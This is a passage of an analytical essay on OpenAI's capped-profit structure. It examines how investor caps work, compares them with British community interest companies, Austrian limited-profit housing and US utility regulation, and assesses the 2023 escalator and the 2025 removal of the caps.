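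Wetter testified that Microsoft had earned about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership by March 2025. The Information, a technology news outlet, put Microsoft's total OpenAI-related revenue at more than $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, including server rentals and sales of Microsoft's own AI assistant. These figures show that large sums reached Microsoft without counting toward its cap. They don't prove that Hood was right, because revenue isn't profit and Microsoft's total OpenAI-related spending was on course to exceed $100 billion.

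The cap doesn't seem to have removed the commercial pressure on OpenAI. Mira Murati, a senior executive at the company, testified that the internal goal cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. According to GeekWire, Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders needed to see that figure to justify their next investment. An investor with a 20x cap has reason to want more revenue until the cap is reached, and one that also sells cloud computing may want it even after that.

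Individuals can also profit outside a cap. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI made or discussed deals with companies in which Altman had an interest, including Reddit and the fusion startup Helion. Weiss points out that such deals weaken a cap's effect even at fair market prices, because they give the individual another way to gain from the capped company's growth.

OpenAI had to buy its computing power somewhere, so buying it from an investor at a fair price takes nothing from the nonprofit. But if an investor that had reached its cap overcharged OpenAI by $1 billion for cloud services, it would gain $1 billion that the cap was supposed to deny it, and OpenAI would have that much less to distribute. A board that wanted to protect the returns above the cap would have to examine the prices of such contracts as carefully as the cap's multiple.

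### How a cap can turn an investor against safety

A cap that does affect an investor's decisions may affect them in the wrong way. Weiss shows this with an invented startup called Alpha, which its owners expect to sell for $100 million. Romeo and Juliette each own half, but only Romeo's payout is capped, with any excess going to a nonprofit. Each can veto decisions about safety.

Alpha's managers want to add a safety feature that would benefit society. It has a 50% chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because of the development costs. The average price would be $105 million, a gain of $5 million. Juliette would receive half of the gain, so she has a financial reason to agree.

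Romeo's interest depends on the cap. Weiss calculates Romeo's payouts at three different levels, and the nonprofit's gains follow from the same numbers:

| Romeo's cap | Romeo's payout without the feature | Romeo's average payout with it | Change for Romeo | Average change for the nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None | +$2.5 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million | +$5 million |
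| $500 million | $50 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million | None |

With a $5 million cap, Romeo gets the same amount whatever happens, so even slight concern for other people would win his support. His share never comes close to a $500 million cap, so under that cap he has the same financial interest as Juliette.

The problem arises when the cap is $50 million, which is what he expects to receive without the feature. If the price rises, his half is worth $60 million, but he has to give $10 million of it to the nonprofit. If the price falls, he gets $45 million. He bears half of any loss and gets none of the gain, so he has a financial reason to veto a feature that would make Alpha safer and, on average, more valuable.

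The nonprofit could offer Romeo $2.5 million to change his mind and still come out ahead on average. But paying him extra for his approval would amount to raising his cap.

Weiss's result depends on a safety feature that makes the company's value less certain, but many safety measures make it more certain. Suppose Alpha has a 50% chance of an accident, and would sell for $70 million if the accident happens and $130 million if it doesn't. A different safety feature would prevent the accident and guarantee a price of $96 million. Juliette, who has no cap, would oppose the feature on financial grounds because her average payout would fall from $50 million to $48 million. Romeo, whose payout is capped at $50 million, would support it because his average would rise from $42.5 million to $48 million.

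A cap near the expected payout makes investors financially cautious, which helps when the safe choice is also the financially cautious one. That is probably true of installing a system to prevent accidents, but it might not be true of delaying a product for a year of testing while competitors release theirs.

Weiss's example only partly applies to OpenAI. Microsoft's known approval rights covered structure, payouts and mergers rather than individual safety measures, so the company didn't have Romeo's veto. It could still have pressured OpenAI by threatening to withhold its next investment.

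### Whether a cap that rarely takes effect shares anything

Feldman and colleagues quote a complaint in the Observer that OpenAI's cap was so high "that it might as well not exist". That is too strong if the cap is meant for a small chance of enormous success. Take the hypothetical company whose investors can receive up to $30 billion, and suppose its lifetime payouts have these odds:

| Distributable value | Chance | Nonprofit receives |
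| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | 90% | $0 |
| $60 billion | 9% | $30 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $970 billion |

The company would pay out $33.4 billion on average, and $12.4 billion of that, or 37%, would go to the nonprofit, even though the nonprofit would get nothing nine times out of ten. Most of the $12.4 billion comes from the 1% chance of a trillion-dollar payout. If that chance were zero and the odds of a $20 billion payout rose to 91%, the nonprofit would get about 11% of the average payout.

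A cap that will probably never apply can therefore have a high expected value for the public. But in the most likely case, the company makes its investors $20 billion and the public gets nothing from the cap. The company has promised to share its profits only if it is extraordinarily successful, so it would be misleading to describe it as sharing its profits with humanity.

Hood remarked that the cap wasn't "terribly altruistic". Altruism depends on how much the giver sacrifices, and an investor who gives up money that will probably never exist sacrifices little. That investor doesn't deserve much credit for generosity, but other people may still benefit enormously if returns do exceed the cap.

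Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's caps did limit investors. Weiss notes that investor pressure was reportedly behind the 2025 restructuring that removed them, and investors who never expected to reach a cap would have had little reason to demand its removal. Even a 100x return came to look less remote when OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in 2025. A stake bought at a $5 billion valuation would have grown a hundredfold on paper, ignoring dilution by later investors. Hood's judgment was reasonable given the odds in 2019, but later investors had lower multiples and so had more reason to worry about their caps than first-round investors did.

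### Whether investors should have had the main say

Investors had to agree to their own caps, since nobody could force them to invest. But each cap also determined when humanity's share would begin, and only OpenAI represented humanity in the negotiations.

How much it matters who set the cap depends on who had a claim to the future profits. On the consent view, those profits belonged to the investors and the company, so nobody else needed to approve the return multiples. If the public already had a claim on them, the company was bargaining on the public's behalf without its authorization, and the investors' agreement to the cap doesn't show that the public got a fair deal.

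On the trustee view, the agent's conduct is what counts. OpenAI can say in its defense that it needed the money and that the risk was real. It also seems to have lowered the multiples as its prospects improved. A trustee could reasonably have accepted a high cap in 2019. But the people bargaining for the public also needed the investors' money to keep their company going, which was a serious weakness in the process.

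Someone who represented only the beneficiaries could have asked each investor whether it would still invest with a cap half as high. Microsoft might well have agreed, because Hood expected most of its gains to come from Azure. If Microsoft's cap was 20x, halving it could have given the nonprofit up to $10 billion more.

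## Profit caps set by law and regulators

In some industries, public officials already represent the people who benefit from a limit on investors' profits. Britain caps the dividends of companies that serve a community, and Austria restricts what the owners of certain housing associations can earn. In the United States, public commissions decide how much profit electricity and gas companies may build into their prices. All three limits have public authorization, which OpenAI's cap lacked.

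### Britain's community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a British company that must benefit a community, for example by running a local bus service. Some CICs sell shares to private investors, and a public official called the CIC Regulator oversees the limits on what those investors can earn.

*The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* originally set two limits on dividends. The yearly dividend on a share could not exceed a set percentage of its paid-up value, which is the money the company received for it. Total dividends could not exceed 35% of the company's distributable profits. A third limit capped interest on loans where the interest depended on the company's performance, since investors could otherwise collect as interest what they couldn't collect as dividends. The regulator could change the figures with a government minister's approval, and had to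 publish any change at least three months before it took effect.

| Period | Yearly dividend on each share | All dividends together | Performance-related interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2005 | Bank of England base rate plus 5 points | 35% of profits | Base rate plus 4 points |
| From 2010 | 20% of paid-up value | 35% of profits | 10% |
| From October 2014 | No limit | 35% of profits | 20% |

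The 2014 change greatly increased the dividends some investors could receive. Suppose that four founders each hold one £1 share in a CIC with £2,858 of distributable profits. The 35% limit allows about £1,000 in total dividends. Each founder can now receive £250, whereas before the change each could receive only 20p, however well the company did.

The CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013) gives the reasons for abolishing the per-share dividend limit. Fewer than a quarter of CICs had shares at all, and raising the limit in 2010 hadn't increased that proportion. Very few CICs had ever declared a dividend, and almost all of those had calculated it incorrectly. The regulator could change the limit but not abolish it, so both houses of Parliament had to approve the *Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2014*.

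CICs also have an "asset lock", which keeps their property in use for the community. According to the government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, a CIC can't transfer assets below market value unless the transfer benefits the community or goes to a charity, another CIC or a similar body. If the company closes, shareholders get back only their original capital and any unpaid dividend. A CIC can dissolve or become a charity, but it can't become an ordinary company. Its investors therefore can't escape the cap by changing the company's legal form, although Parliament could change the law.

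The 35% limit works differently from a cap on each investor's total return. The table compares the two for the hypothetical company whose investors have caps totaling $30 billion, counting everything the company ever pays out as distributable profit.

| Distributable profit | Most investors can receive under caps totaling $30 billion | Most they can receive under a 35% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
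| $20 billion | $20 billion | $7 billion |
| $60 billion | $30 billion | $21 billion |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | $350 billion |

The 35% limit is stricter than OpenAI's cap until profits reach about $86 billion, and much looser after that. It reserves money for the community from the first pound of profit, whereas that cap would have shared far more after an extraordinary success. A company could use both, as CICs in effect did until 2014.

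### Austria's limited-profit housing associations

Limited-profit housing associations own or manage the homes of around a quarter of Austrian households, according to *The system of limited-profit housing in Austria* (Kössl, 2022), a paper by an employee of the associations' national federation. The associations are private companies and cooperatives. By law, their rents must cover the cost of providing the home and no more. That cost can include interest of up to 3.5% a year on the money the association itself has invested in the building.

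The same law limits owners' total yearly payout to the permitted interest rate on the capital they paid in, according to *Art. 1 § 10 WGG Vermögensrechtliche Behandlung der Mitglieder* in JUSLINE's online edition of the act. At 3.5%, owners who had paid in €10 million could receive at most €350,000 a year, however large the surplus. The association must put the rest back into housing. Kössl notes that owners may sell their shares only at nominal value, so they can't profit from a sale either.

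Austria has also tried to close loopholes. Section 10 allows owners to receive other financial benefits only as fair payment for something they provide. The law regulates executives' salaries and requires associations to be independent of the construction industry, so that a builder can't use one to secure overpriced contracts. When one association tried to convert reserves into share capital, a court refused to count the new capital toward the permitted dividend, according to a decision on JUSLINE. Counting it would have let owners raise their own cap by relabeling profits they weren't allowed to receive.

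OpenAI's cap had no known equivalent of the rule on other benefits. Such a rule would have required Microsoft to charge OpenAI a fair price for cloud computing.

In return for the cap, Austria exempts the associations from corporation tax on their main activities and helps fund their building. Turnbull (2025), in *Austria*, reports that public loans or grants typically cover 40% to 50% of the cost of a new development. The loans usually start at an interest rate of only 0.5% to 1%.

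To change the limit, parliament must pass a bill submitted by the Federal Ministry of Economy, Energy and Tourism. The nine state governments supervise the associations. They can inspect all business records and order an association to correct problems, according to JUSLINE's *Art. 1 § 29 WGG Aufsicht*.

### American utilities

An electricity or gas network is usually a local monopoly, so customers can't switch to a cheaper one if it overcharges them. US law therefore requires "just and reasonable" rates, and a public commission decides what that means for each company. The usual calculation is:

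allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (capital invested × allowed return)

If a utility has $1 billion invested and $300 million a year in costs, depreciation and taxes, an allowed return of 7% lets it collect $370 million from customers. Lowering the return to 6% saves customers $10 million a year.

The leading Supreme Court case began in 1938, when the cities of Cleveland and Akron complained about the price of gas from the Hope Natural Gas Company. After hearings, the Federal Power Commission allowed Hope a return of 6.5%, rather than the 8% minimum the company wanted, and ordered it to cut its yearly revenue by about $3.6 million. The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). It held that investors should earn about as much as they would in other businesses with similar risks, and enough for the company to maintain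 its credit and attract capital. The Court judged the order by its overall result rather than by the commission's method of calculation.

A commission normally opens a new rate case to change the return. The utility submits evidence, and customer groups, cities and large businesses can join the proceedings and question its witnesses. The commission issues a written decision, which the parties can challenge in court. The governor appoints the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in some.

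Commissions use the allowed return to set prices in advance, not as a strict cap, so a utility that cuts its costs can often earn more than the allowed return until the next rate case, and one whose costs rise may earn less.

### Public caps and OpenAI's cap

| | British CICs | Austrian housing associations | US utilities | OpenAI from 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | Regulator and minister, or Parliament | Parliament | Public commission | OpenAI and each investor |
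| Are the reasons public? | Yes, after a consultation | Yes, through the legislative process | Yes, in a written decision | Only a brief explanation |
| Who can challenge the figure? | Anyone can respond to a consultation | Voters, through parliament | Companies and customers, in hearings and court | Only the parties to the deal |
| Where does the surplus go? | To the company's work or its community | To housing | To customers, through lower prices | To the nonprofit |

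OpenAI justified its 100x cap on first-round returns only by pointing to the risk. The British regulator described the arguments on both sides, counted the responses and gave reasons for rejecting some of them, so a reader who disagrees with its decision can identify the step that seems wrong. OpenAI gave too little reasoning for anyone to do that with its cap.

Public control of the surplus is also more specific. An Austrian association can't spend its surplus on medical research, because the law reserves the money for housing. OpenAI's nonprofit had no comparable restriction.

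Each of these public bodies answers to one country or state, an arrangement better suited to Austrian rents than to AGI. If an American commission had capped OpenAI's returns, the girl in Azerbaijan would still have had no say in the decision.

### Looser limits and weak supervision

Public authorization doesn't guarantee a strict cap. Britain removed its limit on individual shares mainly to attract investors, and the *Hope* decision requires returns high enough to attract capital. A public body that wants a business to exist faces some of the same pressure OpenAI's board faced when it needed money.

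The people who take part in these decisions may also have more to gain from higher returns than the public does. Of the 38 organizations and individuals who answered the CIC Regulator's questions in 2013, 22 said two dividend limits were too cumbersome, nine disagreed and seven had no view. Funders, investment bodies and CICs were prominent among the critics, while organizations close to the cooperative movement tended to defend the limits. Only two responses came from individuals, and there is little sign that the communities CICs serve took part directly, although they could have.

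Even so, the regulator didn't do everything investors asked. Three respondents wanted to raise the 35% limit to as much as 49%, and the regulator refused because this would leave less for the community. On performance-related interest, eight respondents wanted a higher limit, nine wanted no limit and ten wanted no change. The regulator doubled the limit to 20% but didn't remove it, to stop investors from draining a successful company.

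In the parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2014), Lord Hodgson, who had reviewed charity law for the government, accepted the change but called it "one small whittling away" of the differences between charities and other organizations. He said he saw a yellow signal that day, and that changing the asset lock would be a red one.

When another peer asked how many more CICs would start up, the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, predicted an increase of 10% to 20% within two years. The CIC Regulator's *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) records 2,494 new registrations in the year before the change and 2,727 two years later, a rise of about 9%. Registrations had risen by almost 20% over the previous two years. These figures provide little evidence that the change brought a surge of new companies, but they don't prove that it failed, because they don't separate CICs with shares from the rest.

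Austria is better evidence that a strict limit can coexist with growth. Kössl reports that the associations' rented homes rose from 8% of Austria's housing stock in 1971 to 17% in 2020. According to Turnbull, the associations' own money typically covers only 10% to 15% of a new project, and most of the rest comes from public and bank loans. Because they didn't grow by persuading investors to take large risks for 3.5%, their success is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could have raised billions of dollars under a similar limit.

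A cap also needs someone to enforce it. The CIC Regulator oversaw 37,081 companies in March 2025 and had spent about £380,000 over the previous year, or roughly £10 per company. It received 36 complaints that year and opened no formal investigations. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, suspects that the regulator gets few complaints because the public doesn't know it exists. The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable fundraising, received 73 complaints about CICs in its most recent reporting year.

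That looks more like neglect than regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Austria's arrangement carries a clearer risk of capture, because the federation that represents the housing associations also audits them. The law gives the state governments supervisory powers too, although Turnbull describes the government as uninvolved in the audits. Austria's national audit office examined state supervision in Salzburg, Tyrol and Vienna and found shortcomings (Rechnungshof Österreich, 2019).

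The economist George Stigler made the best-known argument about capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), claiming that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Utility returns give some reason for concern. In *Regulated Equity Returns* (2019), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck found that the gap between the returns allowed to American electric utilities and the interest on government bonds had grown over nearly four decades, and that standard financial models didn't explain the growth. Capture is one possible explanation, though commissioners may also have been reluctant to lower a familiar rate of return as interest rates fell.

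A public cap can be too high, and officials can enforce it badly, but researchers can show this partly because the allowed returns and the reasons for them are public. If OpenAI gave an investor too much, outsiders had to wait for leaks or a lawsuit to find out.

### Whether a regulator could have priced OpenAI

Defenders of OpenAI's private negotiation can object that rental housing and electricity are low-risk businesses. People will still need both in ten years, so officials can estimate a fair return by looking at similar companies. Because OpenAI had no close equivalent in 2019, the *Hope* standard of comparable risk would have given a regulator little guidance.

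A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose again that investors receive either their full cap or nothing, and want to triple their money on average. If a regulator thought OpenAI had a 10% chance of success, it would set the cap at 30x. If the real chance was 1%, investors would need 300x and would refuse to invest. If the regulator instead estimated 1% when the real chance was 10%, it would set the cap at 300x, ten times what investors required. OpenAI and its investors could make the same mistakes, but at least the investors had their own money at risk.

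The British experience also suggests that caps can deter the investors most willing to take risks. Several respondents told the CIC Regulator that its limits discouraged riskier investments, and one fund manager had never invested in a CIC and was very unlikely to do so under the existing rules. If a regulator had set a low cap in 2019, the AI company it applied to might never have been built, leaving the public with no profits to share. Some people would consider that a good outcome because of AI's dangers, but it would have defeated the purpose of a cap meant to raise money.

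This is a good argument against asking a regulator to choose the original multiple, but a much weaker one against asking it to review later changes. By then, a regulator could have seen the original contracts, the company's products and revenue, and what new investors were offering, so it wouldn't have had to start from nothing when estimating the chance of creating AGI. It could have asked what the nonprofit would give up under the new terms, what it would get in return, and whether the company could raise the money without the change.

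The 2005 British rules for community interest companies (CICs) included a useful safeguard for reviews of the dividend cap. Each share kept the limit that applied when it was issued, or when the company became a CIC if that was later. A higher limit could therefore attract new investors without giving more to people who had already accepted the old terms. Parliament ended that distinction in 2014 by removing the per-share limit for all dividends declared from October 1, including those on existing shares.

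A regulator reviewing OpenAI could have applied the same principle. New investors might need better terms because they were still deciding whether to invest. Those who had already invested under a lower cap would have had to show what the public gained by raising it.

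## How OpenAI's cap was raised and then removed

OpenAI didn't hold its early investors to the limits they had accepted. In 2023, it agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. In October 2025, it abolished them, even for people who had invested when the limit was 100x. The nonprofit gave up its claim to returns above the caps and received about a quarter of the company's shares. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show whether this was a fair trade, but evidence from the Musk trial allows a rough estimate.

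### A lower cap that rose every year

When Microsoft was about to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, its cap of about 7x was in line with OpenAI's 2019 plan to offer later investors lower multiples.

However, the agreement also included an escalator, a term that raises the cap by a fixed percentage each year. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the terms to the company's board in a memo that month, and Musk's lawyer questioned Satya Nadella about them in court in May 2026. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that OpenAI would have paid off Microsoft's claim once Microsoft received a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion, on a total investment of $13 billion. From 2025, that amount would grow by 20% a year, plus adjustments for inflation, until Microsoft had received it in full.

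Ignoring inflation, the $92 billion would become about $191 billion after four increases and $570 billion after ten. Microsoft's multiple would rise from 7x to 15x and then 44x. After fifteen increases, it would pass 100x, the figure OpenAI had promised to improve on.

There is a reasonable argument for an escalator, since a fixed multiple becomes stricter the longer investors wait, but 20% is a high rate for this purpose. Someone who invested in 2023 and received the maximum ten years later, after eight increases, would earn about 41% a year, compared with 21% under a fixed 7x cap. A smaller escalator could have protected investors against a long wait at much less cost to the nonprofit.

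It isn't clear what the nonprofit got for improving the first-round investors' terms. Their 100x cap would also rise by 20% a year, according to a 2023 report in The Economist, reaching 619x after ten increases. Microsoft could say that it received its annual increases partly in exchange for its new $10 billion, but the first-round investors had handed over their money four years earlier.

OpenAI said little about the change. In *Smart money*, The Economist wrote that OpenAI had loosened its cap to one based on an annual rate of return to attract investors, but that the company would not confirm the details. When Altman told Congress in May 2023 that binding legal commitments capped profits, Microsoft's board had known about the rising cap for four months. His statement was true, because profits were still capped, but senators were unlikely to infer from it that the limit doubled about every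 four years.

### An excess that could keep receding

OpenAI's rising caps worked much like a debt with 20% interest, which is hard to pay off slowly. Suppose the hypothetical company with $30 billion of caps is now worth $60 billion, its caps rise by 20% a year, and it pays nothing out for ten years.

| Yearly growth in the company's value | Excess today | Excess after 5 years | Excess after 10 years |
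| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $30 billion | $22 billion | $0 |
| 20% | $30 billion | $75 billion | $186 billion |
| 30% | $30 billion | $148 billion | $641 billion |

If the company grows 10% a year, its value more than doubles within eight years, but the excess has disappeared by then. A company that started out worth less than its caps and never grew faster than 20% a year would never produce an excess.

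The escalator also shifted the cost of delay from investors to the nonprofit. According to The Economist, OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until its board decided that it had achieved AGI. Under a fixed cap, investors would have waited longer for the same sum, and the nonprofit would have gained from any reinvestment that made money. With the escalator, every dollar that OpenAI owed investors but kept in the business would add 20 cents to their claim within a year, so reinvestment would help the nonprofit only if it earned more than 20% a year.

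In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid its obligations to investors and employees. Under a fixed cap, the company would have known how much it had to earn to reach that point, but under the terms Microsoft's board had reviewed three months earlier, the amount would increase every year.

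### From capped interests to ordinary shares

Investors also gained leverage over OpenAI's structure. In *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, published in Obsolete in May 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely cited reports that investors in the company's last two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI didn't free its business from nonprofit control by certain deadlines. The first of those rounds had closed in October 2024. The condition concerned control rather than the cap, but Lovely noted that investors were reportedly balking at the caps too.

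On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to unwind the capped-profit structure, an effort known internally as "Project Watershed", according to GeekWire. The plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees, legal scholars and civil society groups objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined it.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control but went ahead with removing the caps. Altman wrote that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Lovely predicted the same day that investors had agreed to waive their $26.6 billion claim because OpenAI was removing the caps. If so, the nonprofit kept its control partly by giving up the returns above the caps.

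Microsoft had to approve the change, and on September 11 the two companies signed a memorandum that gave them 45 days to settle the terms. They completed the recapitalization on October 28. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit was now called, held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

Microsoft gained from the exchange. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's shares at about $135 billion, well above both the $92 billion target and the $110 billion that target would have reached after one increase, and the shares' value has no upper limit. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. That concession gave OpenAI more freedom, but it benefits the nonprofit only indirectly, as a shareholder.

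One cap survived, or at least reappeared. GeekWire cited a report by The Information that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion. These payments are separate from whatever Microsoft earns on its shares.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it got

Under the old terms, the nonprofit's claim was worth V − C, where V is the company's value and C is the sum of the remaining caps, or nothing if C was larger. Under the new terms, it owns 0.26 × V. The old claim is worth more when

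V − C > 0.26 × V, or V > C / 0.74

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026. At that value, the comparison depends entirely on C, which OpenAI has never disclosed:

| Sum of remaining caps (C) | Nonprofit's claim under the old terms | 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | $552 billion | $222 billion |
| $630 billion | $222 billion | $222 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $222 billion |

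The nearest public number comes from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk. According to Luciano-Adams, he testified that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every target amount under the 2023 agreement. That total included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, which was 100 times the $60.8 million value the agreement gave to the intellectual property it contributed. Schizer pointed out that Microsoft's target was about 15 times the nonprofit's and asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times as important.

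This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the nonprofit was also due everything above $275 billion, which was supposed to be its main reward. Schizer's other criticism, that the 20% increases for investors would come out of this residual claim, was stronger. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, rejected Schizer's view that the terms were unfair to the nonprofit. According to Local News Matters, Coates said that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them. The jury decided the case on the filing deadline, so it did not have to resolve their disagreement.

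By October 2025, C was probably above $275 billion, because newer investors had come in and the escalator had started. Suppose all the 2023 caps had risen once, to $330 billion, and the $26.6 billion from the two latest funding rounds had carried caps of 3x, adding $80 billion. C would then be $410 billion. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $90 billion and its shares $130 billion. At the $852 billion valuation a few months later, with C at $476 billion after a second increase, the old claim would be worth $376 billion and the shares $222 billion. On these assumptions, the nonprofit made a good trade at the October valuation but a poor one at the later valuation.

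The 3x is a guess, and the formula leaves out several things that matter, including uncertainty. A valuation is roughly an average over good and bad futures, and the old claim was valuable mainly in the good ones. If OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worth $400 billion or $1.3 trillion, its average value would be $850 billion. With caps of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get either nothing or $300 billion, which averages $150 billion. In the table, which uses a single value, the same claim is worth zero.

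Shares have a weakness too, because a company dilutes its existing owners when it sells new ones. Luciano-Adams cites testimony from OpenAI representatives that the Foundation's stake was approaching $200 billion in May 2026, somewhat less than 26% of $852 billion (about $222 billion). Dilution may explain the gap. New investors would also have reduced the Foundation's old claim by adding caps of their own.

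The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17% a year. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The filing lists $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares. If those rights are the warrant, it added about a fifth to the value of the Foundation's stake. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive more shares the further the price rises above the threshold, but it hasn't published how many.

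The escalator makes a large difference over such a long period. Suppose that the caps totaled $275 billion in 2025, and that OpenAI then raised no more money and paid nothing out until 2040:

| OpenAI's value in 2040 | Nonprofit's claim if the caps stayed fixed | Nonprofit's claim if the caps rose 20% a year | 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0 | $0.3 trillion |
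| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $5.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The shares are far worse for the nonprofit than fixed caps in every row. They are better than rising caps at $1 trillion and $5 trillion, and probably worse at $10 trillion. On these assumptions, the escalator cost the nonprofit more than removing the caps did, although the removal drew far more public attention.

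Assuming that OpenAI pays investors nothing until 2040 makes the escalator look as expensive as possible. If it had paid them off after a stock market listing in 2026, the caps would have had little time to grow. Microsoft might also have invested less without the escalator.

Still, the table shows why the starting point of the comparison matters morally. Comparing the shares with the claim the nonprofit held just before the 2025 exchange, as a defender of the exchange naturally would, leaves out any earlier loss. If a trustee gives a neighbor half of a child's field for nothing and later sells him the other half at a fair price, the sale does not compensate the child for the first half. In the same way, a fair price in 2025 would not make up for extending the escalator to existing investors if OpenAI's board had no good reason to do so.

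### Whether OpenAI's reasons justified the change

Altman's main reason for removing the cap was that he expected many successful AGI companies. He thought the cap had made sense only "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". This argument is fairly plausible, since the cap was meant to address his earlier worry that a single group of investors might capture most of the world's future wealth. If many companies compete, prices should fall, and customers will receive much of the gain without help from a nonprofit.

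Lovely disagreed, taking investors' pressure to remove the caps as a sign that they still saw a trillion-dollar upside. He is right that the caps mattered, but investors could want them removed without expecting trillions. A 100x cap applies only after spectacular success, whereas Microsoft's 7x cap came within reach at a valuation of $500 billion, with several strong competitors in the market. Altman's argument still fails, because even in the competitive world he described, removing the caps gave investors money that they might well have owed the nonprofit.

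A stronger argument from competition is that a company that caps its investors' returns will struggle to raise money when its rivals sell ordinary shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that the new structure "can attract a broad range of investment" and so makes the mission more likely to succeed. The Economist had already reported that the old structure's complexity scared some investors away.

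This is a good reason to offer new investors uncapped shares, but a weaker reason to lift existing investors' caps. OpenAI could answer that it needed Microsoft's approval for any new structure, and that other investors could have demanded their money back. Both pressures were real, but OpenAI had created them by signing the contracts. When Taylor announced the recapitalization, he didn't explain why the old interests couldn't have stayed capped while new investors bought ordinary stock.

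OpenAI's other argument was about timing. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, it would have waited, perhaps for decades, until investors had received their full capped returns. It started 2025 with only about $14 million, according to the tax filing. A foundation that can sell shares now may be able to fund vaccines or defenses against dangerous AI while they can still make a difference. It may also be able to sell them without losing control of the company, since OpenAI says the Foundation's power to appoint and replace directors comes from special voting rights that only the Foundation holds.

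This seems the best of OpenAI's arguments, although it supports a partial exchange as well as a complete one. The nonprofit could have traded some of its claim for shares and kept the rest in case OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. The warrant helps a little in that case, but it gives the nonprofit an undisclosed number of extra shares, whereas the old claim gave it every dollar above the caps.

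Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the two attorneys general from campaigners including the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, objects to the loss of both the caps and a commitment that AGI would belong to the nonprofit. It warns that giving up both would "effectively transfer potentially extraordinary future wealth and power from the public" to investors. The campaigners wrote it in May 2025, five months before OpenAI announced the 26% stake, so they could not weigh what the nonprofit would get in return.

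With the stake included, the exchange favors the public if OpenAI does moderately well and investors if it does extremely well. For example, if the caps totaled $300 billion and OpenAI turned out to be worth $300 billion, the nonprofit would have had no excess to collect under the old terms, but its shares would now be worth $78 billion.

A cautious trustee might prefer this arrangement because it makes a total loss less likely. The first $100 billion would probably also do more good than the tenth $100 billion. But the campaigners worried about an outcome in which a few companies earn a large part of the world's income and many people can no longer earn a living. The exchange cut the public's share most in that outcome, when the public would need the money most. Someone who thinks the outcome is unlikely should probably welcome the shares. But OpenAI designed the cap for that outcome, so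 it is awkward for the company to justify the exchange by how well the nonprofit does in ordinary ones.

### Who could release OpenAI from its promise

Someone who makes a promise normally can't cancel it alone, but the person who received it can release them from it. If a man promises his sister half of whatever he gets for their grandfather's piano, she can agree to take $500 instead, but he can't decide that by himself, even if the buyer would prefer it.

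OpenAI's case is harder because the nonprofit held the legal claim, while OpenAI had told the public that the money was for humanity. The nonprofit's directors could agree to exchange the claim, but humanity had no way to accept or reject the exchange.

From 2019, a charity held the right to OpenAI's returns above the cap, so giving up that right was more like selling a charity's building than changing a plan. OpenAI had also benefited from promising the cap, for example when Altman cited it to lawmakers who were deciding how to regulate AI. A skeptic could say that humanity never accepted OpenAI's offer and that the company was free to change its plans, but that would be a good reply only if the cap had been just a statement on a website.

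OpenAI's best defense is the reservation in its 2019 post. The company hoped the structure would "work until our mission is complete" but warned that it might update its implementation as the world changed. This reservation covered everything the post went on to describe, including the caps, so no careful reader could have thought OpenAI had promised to keep them forever.

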